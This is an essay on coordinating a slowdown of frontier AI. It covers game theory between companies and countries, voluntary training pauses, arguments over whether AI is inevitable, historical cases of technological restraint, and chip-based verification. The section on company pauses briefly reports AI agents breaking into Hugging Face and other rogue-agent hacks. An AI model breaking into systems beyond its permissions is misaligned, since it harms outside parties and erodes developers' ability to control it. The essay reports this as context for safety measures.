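AI companies race each other, and the United States races China. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the race with China keeps the race between companies going, because American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by saying that China would win. If the international race ended, the companies would lose their best excuse for resisting those rules.

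Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think the races between companies and between countries are both stag hunts. The name comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The stag feeds everyone for days and the hare is a small meal, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he expects the others to leave. On this view, companies and countries need a way to see that the others are slowing down, and a witness whom all sides believe, rather than a world government to force them. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the companies could reassure a rival government, and propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness.

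President Trump's remarks suggest that he does not see AI development as a stag hunt. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. That remark alone doesn't show which game he thinks he is in, because anyone who expects China to race should race in both tables. His view of the danger is stronger evidence: he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Someone who thinks that a disaster is very unlikely and that the winner takes everything has the payoffs in the second table, and proof that China was pacing would only make him keener to race.

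His administration is less united than this suggests. The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'* reports that Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, called Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible".

China's response was also hostile, but for a different reason. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. Its editorial warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, but objected to Amodei's terms. ANI's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who pointed out that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while calling for chip restrictions that would widen the American lead.

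Xiang has a point. The tables assume that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to both players, but if it would lock in an American lead, it might be worth only 2.5 to China. China should then race whatever the United States does, even if the other payoffs in the first table stay the same. The same chip restrictions make it safer for the United States to slow down alone. A policy that helps the United States slow down may therefore make a joint slowdown harder.

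Official Chinese statements were mixed. DonanımHaber's *Çin'den yapay zekada yavaşlama çağrılarına yanıt* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused the American executives of spreading fear, while the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for faster work on systems to prevent and control AI risks. Chen also described AI as a main front in the competition between great powers. These statements don't show what China would do if it received an offer it considered fair.

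Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). This is weak evidence for a stag hunt. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would also want such a channel, because neither gains if the other mistakes a runaway AI agent for an attack. The channel doesn't limit either country's AI development, and Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The dialogue could still do more, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines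 on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

Judging by what their leaders say, the race between companies is probably close to a stag hunt, in which each would prefer to slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. The race between countries currently is not, because the American president doesn't believe in the danger that would make it one. That belief could change faster than the underlying interests, especially after a serious accident.

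### What the companies' employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and the forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The list started at 1,171 names and later passed 1,300. It included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an early count that compares signatures with LinkedIn staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were much more likely to sign than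 others. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent, although Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September.

The signatories agreed on developing a way to slow AI development, but not on when to use it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether or when slowing down would be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to begin designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. The wording was broad enough for all of them to sign, so the list is longer but a weaker indication of how many want a slowdown now.

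Schulman said he also signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is useful in itself in a stag hunt. If each company privately wants to slow down but thinks the others don't, a public list of signatories that includes their chief scientists should raise everyone's estimate of p. That still falls far short of 92% confidence in every competitor, and employees don't decide what their companies train.

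### What happened when companies did slow down

Two companies have nevertheless slowed down alone, briefly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan dates the pause to August, but Sam Altman had said by the end of July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Anthropic then stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one in a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute.

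OpenAI used its pause partly to build monitoring tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in time. The pause cannot have cost very much, since OpenAI still released GPT-6 in September and its sales surged. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

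Anthropic's next delay was one of the voluntary steps described in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and did not follow an accident. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to give itself time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

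In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the delay, which the company can use when the run starts. Amodei can still be right that the delay is commercially expensive, since customers wait for a particular model, whereas the forecast is about when AI in general becomes dangerous.

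Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable. He wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) also modelled this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table gives the delay each measure would cause.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
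|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | no estimate |
| 14-day wait after each model | about 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | about 2 months to fully automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all office work | 126 days to superintelligence |

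The agreement between the two columns is limited reassurance, because both come from versions of the same model, built by the AI Futures Project. But their logic is sound. A short wait after each AI model sets research back little, because researchers keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The effects accumulate, so a small wait every time does more than a longer delay applied once.

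Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This is a sensible way to play a stag hunt when neither side knows what the other wants. Few executives would accept it, however. The plan depends on the American lead lasting through the negotiations, and Amodei does not want to take that chance.

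Dario Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. This approach has probably worked for some things. Within hours, Altman matched the promise to admit outside evaluators. But evaluators don't slow a company down much, and it is less clear whether rivals will copy a practice that does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which pushes the others to go faster.

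### Is it a sales pitch?

Many people think that companies call for a slowdown because it is good for business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules to keep out competitors (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). After Amodei's September essay, Sacks added that AI companies fear lawsuits over damaging cyberattacks, and that if they want to slow down they should "stop pretending" they need permission. Others suspect a marketing motive. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher quoted by ANI, says that describing AI as decisive for the future of civilisation raises the companies' valuations.

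Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against Anthropic's six-week delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. The company disclosed the delay in its share prospectus in October, as a risk to investors, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Its new products came out in September and November as usual. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

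The prospectus makes the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement in it carries legal risk, as the blog concedes. Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, but the tables show why it might want to and still not do so. Rules can also serve both a company's interests and everyone else's. The serious worry is that a slowdown that freezes everyone's position benefits whoever is ahead, which in late 2026 is Anthropic.

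Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, thinks that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". The best evidence is Amodei's statement that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. That would be a lot to give up for publicity, although a company worried about lawsuits might have done the same.

People can also sincerely believe a bad argument for racing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) defends Anthropic with some rough numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first and only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes the world less safe. The arithmetic is correct, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, and most of them would have to be wrong. The commenter also leaves out how the other companies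 would respond. In the racing model, with µ = 2, full enmity and no team knowing its own or any other team's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 60% when one of six teams drops out, because the remaining teams have less reason to cut corners.

Outsiders cannot know what Amodei is thinking. But Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and it could let them confirm when pretraining starts, how the company used its chips in the meantime, and whether it keeps to the 14 days.

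## Is advanced AI inevitable, or have profitable technologies been held back before?

Some people think somebody will eventually build advanced AI, whatever Anthropic, OpenAI or any government decides. This is a form of technological determinism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) defines the strong version as the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes. If that is right, people who want a slowdown can only delay advanced AI.

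Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make the best-known recent case that advanced AI is inevitable. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. All three founded Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up that ultimately aims to automate all valuable work.

### The argument from Mechanize

Their argument has five steps:

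1. Every technology needs earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses, so people discover the order of inventions and do not choose it.
2. Once the earlier pieces exist, the invention soon follows, often from several people at once. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, without knowing of each other. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876.
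3. Societies that never met arrive at similar solutions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.
4. A society can do without a technology if it has a good substitute or if the benefits come slowly. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no equal. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.
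5. AI that does whole jobs offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner must still be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Companies and countries that settle for AI as a tool will therefore lose to those that don't.

Barnett and his co-founders conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. They spend only a few sentences on the separate claim that full automation would be very good for people, mainly because of medical cures and material abundance.

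The founders have a large financial stake in this. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google was in talks in August about a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million per employee. Investors had valued the company at $500 million earlier in the year, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026). The founders' essay ends with a job advertisement. All three founders came from Epoch AI, and when they launched the company, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor, according to Fortune.

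None of this makes the argument wrong, and one of its sharpest critics, Luke Drago, also co-founded an AI company. But the job advertisement seems inconsistent with the essay. If a few dozen engineers can hasten full automation, its date is not fixed, and a government with far more power than a start-up can presumably delay it.

### Four things "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable may mean that it will arrive eventually, soon, or in a particular form, or that nobody can affect how safe it is. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

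The Mechanize founders' examples are good evidence that AI will arrive eventually if nobody stops it. If Hall had never studied chemistry, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult discovered the same process independently. Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is indispensable, which matters if one company stops developing AI. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their case is poor evidence about what would happen under a law that binds every company.

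In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes the third step. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although they had slaves who could have pushed carts. The Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long and had no wheeled vehicles to put on it. The Mechanize founders could reply that Mexico City is now full of cars. Drago anticipates this and objects that it makes the claim unfalsifiable, because any missing technology can then be called late. He is partly right, but the claim becomes testable if somebody first lists the technologies that would give quick and overwhelming advantages, then watches whether societies do without them. The list has to come first because judging a technology's importance only after seeing whether anyone built it would not test the claim.

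The second claim, that AI will arrive soon, has much less support, and the founders concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Long delays are common even when nobody wants them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939 (Grace, 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI*). About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. AI's timing has also depended partly on people's choices. Drago notes that Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who expected no return.

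This concession matters because most proposals for a slowdown require only delay. The Mechanize argument conflicts only with a permanent ban, and every step of it is compatible with a six-month pause or with Amodei's extra year or two for alignment research.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, similarly argues that the same outcome can come about in very different ways. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it gradually and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The reply also argues that the founders' determinism undermines their optimism, because if technology shapes society as strongly as they believe, governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may treat those citizens badly.

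It is harder to judge whether AI must take a particular form. *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) argues that household refrigerators run on electricity because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers, although gas could also have worked. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. He would like developers to do the same for AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025) also favours AI tools that do not combine all three of autonomy, generality and high intelligence.

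The cleaning example is a fair reply to both. An employer saves more by replacing a worker than by helping one, and if the last few human tasks hold back growth, there will be strong pressure to automate them too. Subsidies worked for solar panels because a unit of solar electricity is as useful as a unit from coal, but an AI tool that needs a person beside it is less useful to an employer than one that doesn't. So the founders are probably right about the direction of the market, though automating jobs does not require every system to be a general-purpose agent that acts without supervision.

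They offer no argument for the fourth claim, that nobody can affect AI's safety. Technologies that many countries adopted have differed greatly in safety depending on who built them. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl lacked the strong containment building that surrounded most Western reactors, and its explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. The Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania had such a building, and very little radioactive material escaped when part of its core melted in 1979.

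People who treat the four claims as one can also help make them come true. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Witnesses from industry often described AI as unstoppable, and a senior executive of Nvidia said that the "genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, reasoned that a pause would not work because AI was inevitable. A senator who believes this will not put much effort into trying a pause, though the hearings don't show that Congress would have acted if Blumenthal had thought otherwise.

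*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's future are largely disagreements about the history of technology. That history can at least show how often people have given up valuable technologies, and what they lost by doing so.

### Cheap restraint: cloning, supersonic airliners and mirror life

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies that concerns about safety or ethics appear to have slowed drastically. One example is vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes some 500,000 deaths a year. The US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. But the cases differ in how much anyone gave up by holding back, and in several of the best-known cases it was not very much.

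Human cloning is the standard example of a technology that has been held back. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Companies now sell cloned dogs and horses, and Chinese researchers reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly. Technical difficulty alone therefore no longer explains why there are no confirmed human clones.

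Doctors and scientists have refrained from cloning humans for nearly thirty years, mostly by policing themselves rather than through inspections. Anyone who tried it would risk their career and, in many countries, prison. China imprisoned the scientist who edited babies' genes. This restraint has required little sacrifice, since infertile couples have other treatments and an army would have to wait two decades for a cloned soldier. Few people were ever tempted to clone a human, which weakens the argument a journalist made in The Guardian in 2025, citing cloning as evidence that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI".

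Supersonic airliners at first looked more profitable. Airlines had reserved more than 100 of Boeing's planned model when Congress cut off its funding in 1971. Two years later, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Compliance was easy to check, because a sonic boom is audible for miles. Britain and France built Concorde anyway and flew it from 1976 to 2003, mostly across the Atlantic. The American ban stood for 52 years, until President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. It is hard to know how much the ban held supersonic travel back, because Concorde burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it, and a jumbo jet could carry about four times as many people.

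Mirror life is the newest case and the one that most resembles the fear about AI. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins have the same handedness in all known life, and so does DNA. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would be reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread without natural enemies. They asked researchers not to build one and funders not to support the work. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and had stopped.

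The scientists gave up some prestige and possibly a cheaper way to make drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Chemists can make many of these drugs without a living mirror cell, so the commercial loss is small. Nobody checks compliance systematically, although a laboratory building such a cell would need unusual ingredients from a few suppliers. The restraint has lasted only two years, and building the cell was probably at least a decade away anyway. This is an encouraging start, but so far nobody who badly wanted to build the organism has been able to.

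### When more money was at stake

Some countries have forgone large gains by restricting nuclear power. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, estimates that a country sometimes loses tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year through such restrictions. Italy banned nuclear power. American regulators never did, but safety rules increased the cost of building a plant tenfold. Compliance was easy to check because nobody can build a power station in secret. Restraint has lasted for decades in some countries but never took hold in others, such as France.

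The restrictions also slowed the technology's progress. At first, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity reduced the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction, as usually happens with new technologies. From about 1970, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they stopped learning how to build plants more cheaply. A temporary obstacle can therefore weaken the economic incentive to develop a technology for a long time. How far this would apply to AI is uncertain, because a company can improve a model inside its own laboratory without selling it.

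Barnett and his co-founders say that nuclear power was easy to give up because other fuels work about as well, and they are right that this made it much easier. AI Impacts raises another doubt about its own cases, that the people who would have gained were often not the people deciding. Cleaner air, for example, benefits everyone a little, but power companies can't charge for it. The same is true of cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere, which might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented nearly all research on it. By contrast, a company that trains a better AI model can charge for it the same week.

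Ozone-depleting chemicals were profitable for the companies that had to give them up. In the 1980s, factories produced about a million tonnes a year of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve production, and they soon tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every country has since joined the treaty.

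Several things made the CFC phase-out possible. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. Members of the treaty restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to sign expensive, and rich countries paid poor ones to convert their factories. Governments reported their own production, but scientists could also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down, and the emissions fell again. The treaty has held for more than 35 years, despite several years of large-scale cheating.

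Recombinant DNA (DNA that combines pieces from different organisms) was potentially worth more than any of these. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, because bacteria with foreign genes might cause new diseases. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to lift most of the moratorium under safety rules, which required more secure laboratories for riskier work and still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

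Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. The biologists were a small community, a few funders paid for most of their work, and they had nothing to sell yet. Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, started in 1976 and had bacteria making human insulin two years later. From 1979, the institutes substantially relaxed the rules, mainly because the feared accidents had not happened. The moratorium had lasted about seven months and only delayed the profits.

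### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

The worst failure on the list involves a ban that nobody could check. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a convention that bans developing or stockpiling them. The convention took effect in 1975 with no inspectors. American officials accepted this partly because they thought they were giving up little. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which are more reliable, and germs can blow back on the army that uses them.

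The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to make vaccines and medicines. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected the truth but learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001.

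A great power broke the ban for nearly two decades, and its rivals were not sure it was doing so. But most countries have apparently kept to the convention, and no army has used biological weapons on a large scale since. The norm against these weapons and their low military value mostly explain this restraint. Neither would have been much protection if the weapons had been likely to win a war.

### Famous failures and forgotten successes

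All these cases come from lists, and how people compile those lists affects the conclusion. Legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember the weapons arms control failed to stop and forget the ones nobody built. Few people have heard of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or of the radiological "death dust" that three countries abandoned. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

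A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people restrained 30 of 100 dangerous but tempting technologies. If history books mention 60 of the 70 that went ahead but only 5 of the 30 that were restrained, a reader will conclude that restraint works about 8% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

The bias can also run the other way. Maas and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, so their lists don't show how often restraint fails. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts something as a resisted temptation if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from it but held back because of harm to others. Motives like that are hard to establish decades later. An official who cancels an expensive failure has good reason to say it was for safety. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine,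 but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Some apparent successes may also be undiscovered failures. For example, restraint on biological weapons would have looked like a success in 1985, before the secret Soviet programme became publicly known.

The Mechanize founders' list is skewed towards technologies that already existed when governments tried to stop them from spreading. Besides nuclear weapons, they cite three such technologies that governments failed to contain: the printing press, British textile machinery and encryption software. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping an existing one from proliferating, since by then the designs exist and everyone can see the benefits. By this reasoning, a pause on frontier training would be easier than a ban on copying models that anyone can already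 download.

To estimate fairly how often restraint works, researchers would have to list every technology that experts at some date considered feasible, valuable and dangerous, then track what happened to each. Without such a count, nobody can give a percentage, but the cases can still show which conditions helped.

### Which cases resemble AI?

The table scores each case from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The scores are rough judgments, and others would move some by a point. High economic or military value makes restraint harder, while good substitutes and easy checking make it easier. The table includes nuclear weapons because the Mechanize founders consider them the true test.

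| Technology | Economic value | Military value | Substitutes | Ease of checking | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Nearly 30 years so far |
| Supersonic airliners | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 52 years over US land |
| Nuclear power | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Decades in some countries, never in others |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Over 35 years, with one large breach |
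| Recombinant DNA | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | About 7 months, then rules |
| Biological weapons | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Over 50 years, with one huge breach |
| Mirror life | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 years so far |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Failed at first; nine states have them |
| Frontier AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – |

No earlier technology scores 3 on both economic and military value. Cloning, supersonic airliners and nuclear power are therefore weak precedents for a long halt to AI, but they show that a rich country can give up some profit for decades, without a treaty, when its voters are frightened enough.

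Recombinant DNA is the closest commercial parallel to AI. It is a good precedent for a short pause with a definite purpose but not for a halt, since the restraint loosened as soon as the science looked safe and companies had products. AI is also much further along than genetic engineering was in 1974. Maas wrote in 2022 that AI lacked several features that had helped restrain earlier technologies, such as a long development path with nothing to sell on the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. The first two are even more clearly absent now, but public aversion has grown, judging by the backlash against data centres and the prominence of AI in the November midterms.

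Nuclear weapons are the closest military match to AI. The United States built the first bomb largely because it feared that Germany would, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that the fear of falling behind a rival now drives AI too. In 1946, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control through the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews what researchers have concluded from this, including that a plan will not look fair to a country's rivals if it locks in that country's lead. Chinese commentators made the same objection to Amodei's essay in September.

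Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. American protection gave many of the others a substitute for their own weapons, and inspectors could watch reactors and uranium plants. Limiting AI to nine developers would be a large success if the danger grows with the number of developers, but it might not help at all if a single uncontrolled system could cause a global disaster. AI Impacts makes the same point about nuclear power, where two plants are roughly twice as risky as one and a few violations are tolerable.

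The table leaves out how dangerous people believe a technology is, which may matter most. Researchers gave up mirror life quickly because they came to think it might kill everyone, themselves included. Grace argues that AI would belong in the same category if its builders expected it to destroy them, because people have no economic incentive to make something they think is worse than useless.

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize comes close to agreeing. In a comment on Sharpe's essay, he denies that AI companies face a coordination problem. He says an unsafe system would kill its developers along with everyone else, so each company chooses the balance of risk and reward it prefers, and companies differ because they disagree about the facts. This leaves out that a founder who risks eight billion lives counts mainly their own as a personal loss, but would receive an unusually large share of the gains.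 If Barnett is right, though, companies would stop by themselves once they were convinced that the risk was too high, so advanced AI would not be inevitable.

Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, adds in the same discussion that the American and Chinese governments have the power to stop their own companies. He thinks they would need to be much more certain of the danger to do so while a foreign rival kept going. An accident may change minds faster than argument, though not always in a sensible direction. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident, for example, much of the public turned against all reactors, including much safer designs.

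If governments did decide to act, regulators would be well suited to refusing approval. AI Impacts observes that officials are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well. This helps explain how they could block nuclear plants and vaccine trials worth billions. The licensing department that Sanders and Casar propose would probably behave the same way. Supporters of a slowdown might welcome that, but people waiting for a cure might object.

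Frontier AI scores 2 on ease of checking only because training currently takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Even these data centres are harder to judge than a reactor, since one that trains a model can look just like one that runs a search engine. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would monitor large clusters of chips and restrict research into more efficient methods, which could eventually let developers avoid large clusters. If somebody built a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to watch small clusters able to run it, and the score would be closer to that of biological weapons.

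## What would it take to make a slowdown hold?

Most plans for enforcing a slowdown start with compute, because 100,000 chips are harder to hide than an algorithm, which one person can memorize and take to another laboratory. Whether these plans would work depends on how much inspectors can learn about the world's chips, and on how quickly better algorithms would make the chips they miss dangerous.

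### Why chips give governments leverage

Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, knows how to build the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year and charges $200 million to $400 million for each, according to *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. A country building centrifuges to enrich uranium can usually choose among Western, Chinese and Russian suppliers for each part, but it has no such choice for these lithography machines. They are also hard to smuggle. Each one travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes, as economist Barry Eichengreen, statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday point out in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

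The finished chips are concentrated too. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cover about 90% of that capacity, and a few other governments could keep everyone else from buying the equipment to make more chips.

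Training is also much easier to notice than inference, or running a finished model. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that during training, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. Tens of thousands of chips therefore have to work as one machine. Fithian told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, at a site in Texas larger than Central Park. A copy of the finished model needs far fewer chips and can run almost anywhere.

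### What inspectors can and cannot see

An inspector needs to know where the chips are, who is using them and what for. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check all three that could be working within about a year. It focuses on American export controls, with officials, exporters or accredited auditors doing the checking, but the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

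Tax records may make it easier to find the chips. Fithian notes that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers tells the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. These records help a government find chips that a company is hiding, but not chips that another government is hiding, which is the case that worries negotiators most.

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they have to establish that it is only running existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes two gaps that would remain even if they could do this reliably. Inspectors cannot rule out research or training in a data centre they don't know about. And a model that is running legally might be designing better training methods. Inference takes so few chips that catching this would require scanning what users type and what models answer on virtually every cluster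 in the world. Many people would object to that scanning even if they accepted inspectors in data centres.

If states don't trust the monitoring at all, they can fall back on cruder methods. *The Closing Window* mentions letting rivals see everything the chips do or, as a last resort, switching the chips off and letting foreign inspectors confirm it. Good verification makes a pause cheaper as well as more reliable, because chips that are switched off earn nothing.

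A slowdown depends much less on trust when each side can check the other's compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles because they did not trust each other. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that restraint is a question of trust rather than engineering, which is true of a pause that nobody can check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) observes that opponents of a slowdown usually stress the technical difficulty of monitoring, which engineers can at least work on.

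### The hardwired pause

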